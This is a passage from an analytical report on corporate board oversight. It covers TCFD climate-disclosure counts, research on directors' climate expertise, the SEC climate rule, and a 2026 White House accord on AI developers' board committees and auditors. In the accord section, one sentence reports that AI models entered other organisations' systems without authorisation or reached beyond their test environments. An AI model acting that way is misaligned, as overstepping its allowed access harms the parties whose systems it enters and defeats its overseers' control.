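The two reports used different software. For 2022, the models came from Moody's, the credit rating company, and used BERT, the language model that RoBERTa improved on. The Moody's team reduced each disclosure to one yes-or-no question. For the board, the question was whether a company explained how its directors or a board committee supervised climate issues. A search model ranked passages by relevance to each question, and a classifier judged the top ones. As in 2023, one positive passage in any report was enough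 to count the company as making the disclosure.

| Disclosure | Fiscal 2020, Moody's | Fiscal 2020, Bloomberg | Fiscal 2021, Moody's | Fiscal 2021, Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board oversight | 25% | 39% | 29% | 56% |
| Management's role | 18% | 23% | 22% | 37% |
| Risks and opportunities | 53% | 36% | 61% | 55% |
| Resilience of strategy | 12% | 4% | 16% | 9% |
| Greenhouse gas emissions | 40% | 50% | 44% | 60% |

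The change in the sample explains very little of the increase. The 1,365 companies in the 2023 report are what remained of the earlier 1,434, of which the Moody's models had identified about 416 as describing board oversight. Even if all 416 had stayed in the sample, they would make up only about 31% of it. The remaining 25 points must come from the method or the documents.

The two reviews' results may differ partly because of the number of documents. The earlier review covered more than 15,000 reports (between ten and eleven per company), and the later one covered more than 19,000 (about fourteen per company). If the extra documents included climate reports that companies had published separately, the later review would have found more descriptions of board oversight. The reviews also filtered text differently, and a ranking that keeps only the top passages can discard text that a keyword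 filter lets through.

Neither explanation accounts for the figures on resilience and on risks and opportunities, which were lower in the later review. The Bloomberg classifier applied different definitions, which were apparently looser for board oversight and stricter for resilience. Its F1 score of 0.85 on board oversight does not mean it was worse than the Moody's models, which scored 0.958, because each score measures how closely the software matched its own annotators' judgements. The Moody's score also seems to be for whole companies, although the table heading labels it as paragraph-level.

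The TCFD warned readers not to compare the results of the 2023 review with those of earlier years, and it did not present the apparent one-year jump in board oversight disclosure, from 29% to 64%, as progress. Within the 2023 report, disclosure rose by eight percentage points.

Comparing figures only within a single report does not fully solve the problem, because estimates of the change also differ. Between fiscal 2020 and 2021, the share of companies describing board oversight rose by four percentage points according to the Moody's models and by 17 according to Bloomberg's. The first figure suggests that companies had nearly stopped improving, and the second that they were improving very fast. The Moody's models also showed a rise from 5% in fiscal 2017 to 30% in fiscal 2021, in a slightly smaller sample. Many more companies described board oversight in 2022 than in 2017, but the size of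 the increase depends on whose definition is used.

The rankings are more reliable than the percentages. In both reports, larger companies described board oversight more often than smaller ones, European companies ranked first among the regions, and energy companies ranked first among the industries, with technology and media last. But the middle of the rankings changed. North American companies rose from fourth of the five regions to second, and transportation companies rose from second-last among the industries to third, so a small gap between two industries is weak evidence that one does better than the other.

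### Why companies that called governance easy often left it out

In spring 2022 the TCFD surveyed companies that were following its recommendations or planning to. Nearly three quarters of about 200 respondents said that both governance disclosures were very or relatively easy to make. The task force offered two possible reasons why the figures in the same status report were low even so. Companies might have trouble getting their boards and senior managers to agree to publish the information, or the software might be missing relevant text.

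The next year's figures support the second reason, at least for the board. With the new classifier, board oversight for fiscal 2021 was slightly more common than a description of climate risks and opportunities, and by 2022 it was the fourth most common of the eleven items. Management's role stayed lower, at 44%, so the software may not fully explain the result for that item.

The survey and the count also covered different companies. The TCFD sent the survey to about 4,500 organisations that had signed up for its updates and received 399 replies. Of the 206 companies that had decided to implement the recommendations, 75% said they had described board oversight for fiscal 2021. The other two figures for that year are 29% and 56%, but the 75% comes from volunteers who reported on themselves. Most of the companies that called the disclosure easy had made it. The companies in the review that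 had published nothing may never have tried, and we can learn little from the survey about what they would have found difficult.

The task force's first reason, a board's reluctance, is plausible. A general statement is easy to write, but it is a public claim about what directors do, and after *Marchand* a company's lawyers might prefer not to describe a process that its minutes cannot support. A cautious company will either leave the item out or write something vague. Only leaving it out would lower the count, although readers would learn almost nothing more from a vague statement.

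Lack of staff or money probably matters too. Among surveyed companies that did not yet publish any climate-related financial information, 38% gave a lack of resources as the main reason. A lack of resources fits the difference between large and small companies better than boardroom reluctance does, because small companies also have boards.

### Judging quality

The TCFD said its review "was not designed to assess the quality" of disclosures. A Toyota disclosure that it reprinted in 2022 illustrates how much this leaves out. Toyota wrote that its board discusses climate issues at meetings, guides and reviews business plans, and monitors progress against targets. This closely follows the TCFD's guidance and would suit any carmaker. But Toyota then described its board's 2021 decision to invest in Toyota Green Energy, a joint company with Chubu Electric Power and Toyota Tsusho that would obtain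 and manage renewable energy sources in Japan.

The second part is much more useful because it names an investment that a reader can look up. It still omits how often the board discussed climate, who briefed it and whether anyone objected. Toyota would probably have been counted the same way without the second part, because the general part already answers the yes-or-no question. The task force said it chose such examples to give companies ideas and that they did not represent best practice.

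There is some evidence on quality, but it consists of opinions. In the 2022 survey, 88% of the 173 respondents who did not prepare disclosures thought quality had improved since 2017. Only 42 of the 173 were investors or others who used the disclosures to make financial decisions, and the rest included consultants who helped companies write them. The respondents had also chosen to follow the TCFD's work, and the TCFD cautioned against extrapolating from the results. The question covered climate disclosure in general, so respondents may have been thinking of better emissions data rather than better accounts of what boards do.

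Grading governance text properly would need a scale, perhaps a simple one that gives a point each for naming the committee, stating the number of briefings, identifying the executive who gives them, and describing a decision. Toyota's passage would get one point out of four. Two readers could apply the scale and compare their results, as Bloomberg's annotators and experts did, and a classifier could learn from their marks. The F1 scores suggest that software handles governance questions well, so the main obstacle is agreeing on what a good answer contains.

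Regulators can go further because they can ask a company for explanations. The TCFD noted in 2023 that the UK's Financial Reporting Council, which oversees accounting and reporting, had reviewed how well companies explained the link between their net-zero targets and their financial statements. The TCFD also reported that the European Securities and Markets Authority had made climate matters a priority for checking companies' 2022 reports, and that the SEC had set up a group to look for gaps and misstatements in climate disclosures.

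The British review was about targets, but its method would also work for governance. A reviewer has to check whether two parts of a report are consistent, for example whether a company that promises to close its coal plants by 2035 has shortened their useful lives in its accounts. A classifier that labels one paragraph at a time cannot do this. For boards, a reviewer would compare the description of a committee's work with the committee's charter, and the claim to monitor targets with the company's results.

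### Counts since 2023

The IFRS Foundation took over the monitoring when the task force disbanded. It published its first report (IFRS Foundation, 2024), addressed to the chair of the Financial Stability Board, on 12 November 2024, according to Latham & Watkins' *IFRS Foundation Reports Progress on Corporate Climate-Related Disclosures*. The Foundation found that some 82% of companies disclosed information in line with at least one TCFD recommendation, according to the investment magazine IPE.

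The equivalent figure in the TCFD's last report was 90%. A different mix of companies could easily produce a fall from that level, so the fall doesn't show that companies had started disclosing less. The TCFD's figure for board oversight dropped from 64% to about 42% when it added smaller companies.

The same problem affects the newer figures for Europe. Board Agenda's *Environmental risks get sidelined in corporate reporting* (2024) gave disclosure rates of 70% for board oversight, 84% for greenhouse gas emissions and 22% for the resilience of strategy. The task force had found that 71% of large European companies disclosed board oversight for fiscal 2022, but only 55% of its wider European sample did, so the 70% figure shows either no progress or a 15-point improvement, depending on the baseline. The order of the subjects is more stable, with resilience again last and the integration of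 climate risk into companies' overall risk management, at 29%, again second-last.

The OECD counts by market value instead of by number of companies. *Corporate Sustainability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) reports that companies making up 70% of global market capitalisation disclosed board oversight of climate issues in 2024, up from 53% in 2022. One company worth $3 trillion therefore counts as much as a thousand companies worth $3 billion each. This suits an investor who holds the whole market, but a handful of very large companies can move the total by several points when they change their reports.

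The OECD also found that companies making up 65% of market value consider climate change a financially material risk, slightly less than the share that report board oversight. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance post takes this as a sign that boards increasingly recognise climate as a core financial matter. It is at least as likely that companies mention board oversight because a sentence about it is easy to add, even if they consider climate immaterial.

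Companies can also answer a questionnaire, which avoids the need to search their reports. CDP's *Scaling the Standard 2025* (2025) counts more than 24,800 companies, worth two thirds of global market value, that disclosed through CDP's questionnaire in 2024. CDP had by then aligned the questions with IFRS S2. This count is by far the largest, but it includes every company that took part, however well it described its board. A structured questionnaire puts the governance answers in the same place for every company, which would make them easier to grade. It does not verify them, and a company can exaggerate in a questionnaire as it can in an annual report.

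### Testing whether oversight cuts emissions

The TCFD's reviews recorded whether companies published emissions figures, but not whether the figures fell, so their percentages cannot show whether companies that describe board oversight also emit less.

Comparing the emissions of companies that describe board oversight with those of companies that don't would be misleading. Energy companies were the most likely to describe board oversight in all three years of the 2023 review, and they are also among the largest emitters. Companies that describe oversight might therefore emit more than the others, whatever their boards had achieved.

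A fairer test would take companies of similar size in the same industry and compare how emissions changed after a company first described its board's oversight with how they changed at companies that had not yet done so. Even then, investor pressure could explain both the disclosure and any emissions cuts. In the 2022 survey, 77% of the companies implementing the recommendations said investors were asking for the information, and investors who ask for a governance section often want emissions cuts too. Only 26% said a law or regulation required them to report. A law with a size threshold would allow a better test, because companies just above the threshold have to report and otherwise similar companies just below it do not.

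Any such test would also need reliable data. About a third of the large companies in the 2023 review, and nearly half of the smallest ones, published no emissions figures for fiscal 2022. For fiscal 2021, the two classifiers must have disagreed about board oversight for at least a quarter of the companies, so a researcher could find that oversight goes with lower emissions using one set of labels and find no such link using the other.

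## Directors with climate expertise and what the research finds

A board may supervise climate risk better if its directors understand it. In March 2022 the SEC proposed that American listed companies disclose whether any director had expertise in climate risk and how often the board discussed the subject. The final rule, which the SEC adopted by three votes to two on 6 March 2024, required neither disclosure. *SEC Adopts Climate Disclosure Rule*, by ISS-Corporate, lists the expertise disclosure among the items the SEC removed. According to law-firm commentary on JD Supra, companies would not have had to name the directors responsible for climate risk either.

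### Why the SEC dropped the question

According to the Climate Governance Initiative's *SEC climate disclosure rule 2024*, a briefing for directors, the final rule would still have required a company to describe any board oversight of climate risk, whether or not the risk was material, and to identify the committee in charge. Under the text of the rule, *17 C.F.R. § 229.1501*, the company would also still have had to fully describe the relevant expertise of the managers who assess and manage climate risk. An electricity company would therefore have described the qualifications of its head of sustainability but not those of the directors who supervise that person.

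The case for asking companies about directors' climate expertise is that investors want this information. Many institutions with net-zero targets check whether the companies they own have directors with such expertise, according to *Who's the Climate Expert on Board?* (2024), a post by the index and research firm MSCI, but companies use different criteria when they claim to have these directors. Asking every company the same question in a legal filing would have made the answers easier to compare. American companies already have to explain in the proxy statement what experience qualifies each director, but they choose which experience to mention.

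The case against asking companies whether they have a climate expert on the board is that the question would influence whom they appoint. A company could truthfully answer no, but few would want to, and the easy remedy is to recruit an expert. A board of twelve can't include a specialist in every risk the company faces, and the other directors may leave climate to the expert. JD Supra reports that the SEC scaled back the governance items after commenters raised concerns, and that the agency stressed it did not intend to mandate a particular governance structure.

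The SEC had already debated the same question for cybersecurity. In 2022 it proposed that companies disclose directors' cybersecurity expertise, but it dropped the item from the final rule in July 2023. It accepted that managers design and run a company's defences, and that directors with broad experience of risk and strategy can supervise them without being specialists. The cybersecurity rule took effect, unlike the climate rule, and requires companies to describe the board's oversight of cyber risk, name any committee responsible, explain how directors learn about the risk, and describe the relevant expertise of managers.

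That reasoning fits Blue Bell. Its directors needed managers to send them the listeria results, but they did not need to be microbiologists. The reasoning fits climate a little less well, because much of the climate information a board receives consists of forecasts over decades. A director who can't tell a cautious scenario from a convenient one has to rely on the managers who chose it. The ISSB took a middle course by asking how a board judges its own skills.

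The SEC now objects to the whole rule. In *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), it argues that Congress never gave it the power to require such detailed disclosure on a single subject, that the item on the board's role overlaps with an existing requirement on risk oversight, and that the rule intrudes on corporate governance, which Congress has traditionally left to the states. The SEC also expects that such a rule would lead every company to devote significant board time to climate. Supporters of disclosure would probably agree, but see this as a benefit.

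No company has had to comply with the SEC's climate disclosure rule. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *SEC Climate Rescission* (2026) explains that business groups and Republican-led states sued to stop the rule, while environmental groups sued because they thought it did too little for investors. The SEC suspended the rule in April 2024 and stopped defending it in March 2025. That July it asked the federal appeals court hearing the cases to decide them anyway, but in September the court put them on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or defended it. The SEC proposed to rescind the rule in May 2026.

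The proposal drew more than 19,000 comments, most of them copies of three form letters, according to Mondaq's *Rescinded, Required, Pending* (2026). On 31 August the SEC told the court that it was still reviewing the comments. A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) expects final versions of several of the agency's disclosure proposals in early 2027, and the rescission could be among them. If the SEC finishes the rescission while the lawsuits are pending, the court could dismiss them as moot (DLA Piper, 2026) without ruling on whether the SEC had the power to adopt the rule.

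A new lawsuit over the rescission is likely. ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors, argues that the SEC has not justified rejecting its own analysis from two years earlier. The coalition cites a federal appeals court decision that struck down the SEC's attempt to repeal part of its rules on proxy advisers, the firms that recommend how investors should vote.

### Counting the experts

MSCI tried to answer the question that the SEC dropped. It counted a director as a climate expert if the director's published biography met at least one of six criteria:

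- an earlier executive job that required technical climate knowledge
- a climate-related professional certificate or graduate degree
- a leading role in a climate network or non-profit
- a public-sector post as a climate executive or expert
- an academic post in a climate, clean-energy or environmental field
- a senior position in climate or environmental consulting

A biography that merely claimed "climate expertise" did not count.

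In August 2024 MSCI applied these criteria to 164 companies that Climate Action 100+, an alliance of investors, had singled out for their large emissions. It found 78 experts among 1,986 directors, or 4%. They sat on the boards of 57 companies, 18 of which had more than one. The other 107 companies had none. Half of the experts qualified through executive experience.

The share of companies with at least one climate expert was 48% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 36% in the Americas and 20% in the Asia-Pacific region. Part of this difference may come from how MSCI counted experts. For companies with two-tier boards, such as those in Germany, it included the management board as well as the supervisory board, so more people could qualify. The comparisons between industries are based on small numbers. Energy had the highest share, at 44% of 39 companies, and consumer staples the lowest,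 at 20%, or two of ten companies.

Under the criteria, a professor of environmental science qualifies even with no financial background, while a former finance director who has chaired the board's climate committee for ten years does not, unless something else in his biography meets a criterion. The biographies come from the companies, typically from the proxy statement. MSCI ignored vague claims in them, but it could not count a relevant job that a company had left out. Anyone counting AI experts on the boards of AI developers would face the same choices about what qualifies as expertise and what evidence to use.

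In its post, MSCI counted climate experts on boards but did not test whether boards with experts cut emissions. A simple comparison would mislead here too, because energy companies had the most experts and also have high emissions. Academic researchers have tested for effects on climate policy and emissions, but the studies described next examine directors' characteristics other than expertise, such as life history, political donations or gender.

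### Directors who lived through disasters

The study with the clearest result on emissions, *Climate Boards* (2024), examines directors' experience of severe natural disasters earlier in their careers rather than their climate knowledge. Kim, Minton and Williamson matched American storms, floods, wildfires and other climatic disasters since 1960 that caused at least $1 billion of damage to the headquarters of companies where each director had worked. They excluded the company whose emissions they were studying, so that its own disasters could not explain its policy.

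The sample covers 2,636 listed American companies and 16,353 company-years. Companies that had one more director with climate expertise for every ten on the board emitted about 3% less per dollar of sales, counting emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. They were also 5% more likely to give the board the highest responsibility for climate policy, according to their answers to CDP's questionnaire. The regressions allowed for differences between industries in each year, so the emissions result does not simply reflect software companies emitting less than cement makers.

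A 3% reduction is modest. A company that emits 500 tonnes for every million dollars of sales would emit 485 instead, and if its sales grew by 10%, its total emissions would still rise by nearly 7%. The measure of experience is also rough, because a director whose employer was headquartered in Houston during a hurricane may have been living in Chicago.

Kim and colleagues considered two explanations. Directors who have seen a disaster might learn that climate risk threatens profits, or they might come to care more about preventing harm to other people. They favour the second, partly because emissions were lower when these directors sat on governance, audit or sustainability committees, but not when they sat on risk, finance or compensation committees. If the directors were acting on knowledge of financial risk, one would expect an effect when they sat on the risk committee. Disaster experience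 over the past twenty years also had twice the effect of experience over the past five, whereas information about risk should matter most when it is recent.

The committee evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. A risk committee may have little say over emissions, whatever its members believe. The researchers also compared several types of committee, disaster and company, and with enough comparisons some will differ by chance. But if they are right, the SEC's question would not have identified these directors, because they differed from others in what they cared about, which a biography listing qualifications would not reveal.

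Kim, Minton and Williamson (2025) add a better test in *Climate Boards*, the later version of the paper, using the deaths of directors. A company does not choose when a director dies, so if its emissions change after it loses a director with disaster experience, its own climate plans probably did not cause both. They regard the result as causal evidence. However, deaths in office are rare and most boards appoint a replacement fairly soon, so the test has few cases. They also found that companies with more of these directors did no worse financially or operationally, which is evidence against the concern that such directors pursue their values at the stockholders' expense.

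### Donations, diversity and delivery

Lerner and Osgood (2025), in *Greens in the boardroom*, measured directors' views by their political donations. They matched about 88,500 directors of American public companies to campaign contribution records from 1990 to 2023. They classed a candidate as green if at least half of environmental groups' spending on the race supported that candidate. A director counted as "Light Green" if at least half of their donations went to green candidates, and "Dark Green" if all of them did.

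Political donations are a sensible way to learn what directors believe, since they cost money and aren't made for an annual report. The main weakness is that only 39% of directors gave anything, so the researchers have no evidence about the views of the rest. Directors may also donate for reasons unrelated to climate, and one who gives to a senator because of her position on taxes would still count as green if environmental groups backed her.

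The differences are small. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of green directors was associated with a 1.2% increase in a company's predicted chance of reporting to CDP, a 1.1% increase for appointing an executive-level sustainability officer, and a 0.7% increase for joining a pro-climate business group. Lerner and Osgood call these increases meaningful because fewer than 10% of companies took such steps. That makes sense if the figures are percentage points, since a rise from 8% to 9.2% is an increase of about one seventh. They also found that companies with strongly green directors were more likely to make ambitious commitments to cut emissions. They describe these findings as associations, and none of the outcomes is a reduction in emissions.

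The largest body of research is on the share of women on boards. According to a review in *Female Directors, Family Firms, Climate Talk and Climate Walk* (Bergmann, Velte and Requejo, 2025), most earlier studies found that companies with more women directors disclose more about their emissions and emit less. A growing minority of studies have found otherwise. Haque (2017) found that boards with more women started more carbon-reduction initiatives but did not achieve better carbon performance.

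Bergmann and colleagues tested this disagreement with European companies and the emission targets they reported to CDP. They separated "climate talk", such as voluntary disclosure and setting targets, from "climate walk", which includes meeting those targets. Having more women on the board was linked to more climate talk, but they found no corresponding link to climate walk. They had predicted this result because, in their view, companies seek public approval, and publishing a target earns it sooner than several years of emission cuts.

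Finding no link with delivery is harder to interpret than finding one. A target set in 2021 for 2030 can't yet count as met or missed, so researchers have fewer cases to study and could miss a modest effect. The distinction between talk and delivery still helps in reading the other studies, because a company can appoint a sustainability officer, set a target and publish a CDP report within a year without changing anything at its factories. Lerner and Osgood measured mostly talk, while Kim and colleagues measured emissions as well as policies.

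### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how directors are classified. A director can count as a climate expert for holding a certificate, as green for donating to a senator, or as experienced for having worked near where a hurricane struck. These groups probably overlap only a little, so a finding about one is weak evidence about the others.

Including many estimated emissions figures in a study will also make a real effect look smaller than it is, because an estimate can't reflect anything a particular board did. Kim and colleagues took their emissions data from Trucost, a data company that estimates emissions for firms that have not published them.

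The biggest difficulty in measuring the effect of directors with climate expertise is that companies choose their directors. Suppose an electricity company decides to close its coal plants and then recruits a former wind-power executive. Its emissions fall after she arrives, and a regression would attribute the drop to her appointment. Comparing companies within the same industry does not solve this, because the decision to close the plants is what sets this company apart from its rivals. Comparing the company with its own past does not solve it either, because the plan and the appointment came at about the same time. Directors also choose companies, and someone who cares about climate may refuse a seat at a company that plans to do nothing about it.

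To show that directors cause a difference, a study needs a change in the board or its members' experience that the company did not plan. A director's death is one example. Kim and colleagues describe another in work by Huang, Jiang, Xuan and Zhou, who found that a natural disaster at one company changed the environmental and social ratings of other companies that shared a director with it. Those companies could not have chosen the director because of a disaster that had not yet happened. However, the ratings come from outside firms and may partly reward better reporting.

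Gender quotas for boards offer a third source of evidence. The EU has adopted a directive on the share of women on listed companies' boards, and a company that has to change its board to comply is closer to an experiment than one that volunteered. Researchers could compare such companies with similar ones that already met the quota, but the effects would be hard to separate from those of European climate reporting rules introduced in the same years. Most of this literature uses plain regressions, which can show which boards go together with which policies but not that appointing a particular kind of director would lower a company's emissions.

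### ExxonMobil after 2021

Contested elections can also change a board against management's wishes, and the best-known example is ExxonMobil's. In December 2020 Engine No. 1, a small investment firm that owned about 0.02% of the company, nominated four candidates for its board. The firm argued that Exxon had spent badly on oil and gas projects, had no credible plan for a world that used less oil, and had outside directors who lacked energy experience. Management opposed all four candidates, and in May 2021 stockholders elected three of them to the twelve-member board.

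Gregory Goff had run an American refining company. Kaisa Hietala had built up the renewable fuels business at Neste, a Finnish refiner. Alexander Karsner had been the US assistant energy secretary for efficiency and renewable energy. Hietala would qualify as a climate expert under MSCI's criteria, Karsner probably would, and Goff probably would not. Engine No. 1 did not campaign on climate expertise alone, and the large index funds that backed some of its candidates also cared about returns.

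Exxon's stated plans did change. In early 2021 it promised to spend $3 billion on low-carbon projects by 2025, and that November it raised the plan to $15 billion by 2027. In January 2022 it announced an ambition to reach net-zero emissions from the operations it runs by 2050. The ambition excluded emissions from customers burning its fuel, which make up the great majority of emissions connected with any oil company.

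Exxon's oil and gas production grew from about 3.7 million barrels a day in 2021 to about 4.3 million in 2024, counting gas by its energy content. In October 2023 it agreed to buy Pioneer Natural Resources, a Texas shale producer, for almost $60 billion. The board approved the deal unanimously, so the directors Engine No. 1 had put forward voted for one of the largest oil acquisitions in decades. That does not necessarily mean they had failed, since Engine No. 1 had complained about wasteful spending, and a director could consider cheap Texas oil a good investment.

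It is hard to say how much of the change in plans the new directors caused, because nobody can observe what Exxon would have done under its old board. Exxon set up its low-carbon business in February 2021, before the vote but after the campaign had begun, so the threat of losing seats may have mattered as much as the new directors themselves. Several European oil companies had already announced net-zero ambitions, and high oil prices after 2021 gave Exxon more money to spend.

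The election also had political consequences. In June 2024 Republicans in the House of Representatives published a report accusing investors of colluding as a "climate cartel". The report cited an internal email saying that a Climate Action 100+ plan to replace Exxon directors would "show (Climate Action 100+) has teeth", according to a Reuters story in BOE Report (2024). CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, replied that this was collaboration, not collusion. A fund that wants to repeat the campaign now has to consider legal risk as well as its chances of winning.

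### Voting against directors over missing disclosure

Few investors nominate their own candidates. Most can only vote for or against the company's nominees, who usually win by a wide margin. In January 2024 Exxon sued two investors to keep a climate proposal off its ballot. CalPERS responded that May by voting against the entire board, including directors it had helped elect in 2021, but all of the directors won re-election.

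Smaller protest votes are common, and missing climate data seems to cause some of them. Garel, Michaely and Romec (2025), in *Climate Disclosure and Director Elections*, studied more than 1,800 American public companies from 2017 to 2022. They treated a company as not disclosing its emissions if Trucost had to estimate them. Directors of these companies received significantly less support than directors of companies that published at least some figures, even after the researchers allowed for other differences between the companies.

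Support rose noticeably at companies that began to disclose. This is somewhat better evidence than the comparison between companies because it follows the same company over time. However, a company that starts publishing its emissions may improve other things that investors like in the same year. Sustainable funds and "universal investors", which own shares in nearly every large company, cast many of the opposing votes. So did investors who had supported climate proposals from other stockholders, which makes it more likely that these votes were about climate.

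The undisclosed information in this study is emissions data, so its results do not show that investors punish a company for failing to describe its board's oversight or for having no climate expert. A company that publishes nothing about its emissions probably publishes little about its board too, and the votes alone can't show which omission investors objected to. Investors also notice a missing number much more easily than a vague paragraph about governance. A company could satisfy many of these voters by publishing its emissions, whether or not they were falling.

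Garel and colleagues expect more funds to vote against directors, because large American investors have become reluctant to support stockholder proposals that tell a company what to do. Votes on such proposals are not legally binding but do put pressure on companies. Attanayake (2026) reported in October, in *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*, that the SEC wants to make these proposals harder to bring. That would leave the vote on directors as one of the few tools every stockholder still has.

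Large fund managers have also become more cautious about explaining their votes. Under SEC guidance issued in February 2025, a big investor may have to file much more detailed reports about its holding if it makes its support for directors conditional on a change in policy. BlackRock then cut its meetings with companies by around 28% that year, and Vanguard by 44%, according to Governance Intelligence. A fund can still vote against a director without a meeting, but the company then has to guess why. Garel and colleagues studied votes only up to 2022, before the guidance, so investors may now penalise missing climate data less often.

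## What laws and pledges ask of AI developers' boards

Shareholders can vote against the directors of a company that hides its emissions. They have less influence over AI developers, some of which have never sold shares to the public. Governments have responded since 2025 with state laws in the United States, a code of practice in the European Union and a voluntary pledge at the White House.

A government can require a board to act, for example by setting up a safety committee, or require the company to disclose what its board does. A company can do either without the other. One with no climate committee could follow the TCFD's governance recommendation by saying it has none, and a signatory of the White House Accord could run an excellent safety committee without ever mentioning it in public.

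### The four layers of the White House Accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September 2026. Microsoft is not among the six. The accord's full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: A Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities" (ABP Live, *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*). Trump told federal agencies the same day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The commitments fill a single page, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

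Signatories agreed to four layers of controls and audits, according to the trade publication Infosecurity Magazine. The base layer consists of internal controls, under which companies monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and companies should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. That last item follows several incidents. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed that models reached beyond their test environments.

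An internal team then checks that the controls work and that the problems it finds are fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator separately assesses the controls. Allowing either one leaves companies a wide choice, since an auditor typically compares a company's practice with a written standard, while an evaluator may test the model itself.

An independent board committee oversees the arrangement, receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify. A signatory's committee should therefore not have to rely on managers alone, as Blue Bell's directors did to learn about listeria.

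The committee's task is to see that identified problems get fixed. The four layers do not give it authority to decide on training or release, although a company may grant that authority separately. A company could release a model in March, receive a critical audit in April, show its committee a repair in June and still comply with the accord.

The word "independent" also needs a definition. ABP Live takes it to mean that the committee is separate from management. W. J. Rankin, a Blue Bell director, would have passed that test, but the Delaware Supreme Court doubted his independence. Founders who control a company may likewise have long relationships with its outside directors.

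### Who checks, and what signatories have done

None of the four layers includes publishing anything. According to Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the stated purpose is to give companies, customers and the public more confidence that advanced systems are safe. But the auditor's findings go to the board committee, and customers can read them only if the company chooses to share them.

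No one outside the companies is assigned to check whether they comply with the White House agreement. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the administration announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the signatories accepted that it may make sense over time to turn the measures into law.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might still be able to act, because it can pursue companies that deceive consumers and has long treated a broken public promise about privacy or security as deception. A developer that advertised an independent auditor it had never hired would be an easier target than one that had promised nothing. This is one of the better arguments for a public pledge, but it is weaker for a vague pledge, because the FTC would first have to show what the company had promised. Trump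 named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, and Duball noticed that he left out the FTC. But the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October.

The task force had adopted its charter by mid-October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. On 3 December it met the signatories and set the first dates. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's description of them as official deadlines for a "nonbinding accord". The White House statement, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, contains these milestones:

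- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team, hires an external auditor and announces a process for putting its internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each company has minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance with the accord.

The order of the deadlines is a little strange. Companies are to hire the auditor a month before they need to have the minimum standards that it would check. They are also to hire it before the board committee has to meet, so at a company without an existing committee, managers will probably choose the firm that assesses their own work. In financial reporting, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 addresses this problem by having a listed company's audit committee hire, pay and oversee the outside auditor.

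One meeting by the end of January is also a modest target. The committee required by the Caremark settlement had to meet at least four times a year. The milestone for internal teams may change little, since many developers already have safety teams, as Crowell & Moring note. The first definite public disclosure is the announcement due by 31 December, which concerns a process for introducing controls and could be specific or boilerplate.

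### The argument about the auditor

According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the companies wanted to give Americans and their customers confidence that the technology works as intended. He called the accord a start that the whole industry could agree on, and stressed that boards would independently review what the auditors reported. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said there was no conflict between innovation and safety.

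The practical argument behind these remarks is speed. Congress is at an impasse on AI, while six rival companies can agree on a page of commitments in an afternoon and hire auditors within months. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the framework in many ways a positive step towards an industry standard but thinks it leaves questions open. An outside evaluator would also improve on the usual arrangement, in which the company that builds a model is the main judge of its safety.

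Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, supports outside assessment but sees a large gap in the accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the signatories did not define who is qualified to assess them, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. She gives the example of a firm that accepts a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report on controls it had helped design. Customers could easily read the report as an endorsement of the whole system.

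Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, as the article discloses, so rules that favoured accredited assessors would bring it business. Her description of the gap doesn't depend on that interest. Kumari's news report *US AI accord* also describes the lack of a common auditor and a single testing method. Financial auditing has the kind of rule the article recommends, since Sarbanes-Oxley bars a listed company's auditor from designing the financial information systems it audits.

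Her remedy deserves more caution than her diagnosis. Accreditation shows that a firm follows good procedures, but a small unaccredited research group might know much more about how a model could help someone make a pathogen. Desai partly accepts this, writing that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. Her most useful proposal for readers outside the company is that reports should state their scope, limits and material findings, so that boards, regulators and customers can judge how far to rely on them. If companies published such reports, the accord's auditors would be producing something close to disclosure.

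The signatories could settle these questions themselves, because they agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. But Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the developers' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A common rule on auditors' qualifications is much easier to defend than an agreement on the pace of development, but company lawyers may still keep the meetings cautious and the standards general.

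Other critics reject the whole approach. Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. A board committee can do little about the race, and if its company stops while others continue, the committee has to justify the cost to the owners. But legal liability and board oversight are compatible, because directors who fear a large damages claim have more reason to read the auditor's report.

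### California's and New York's published frameworks

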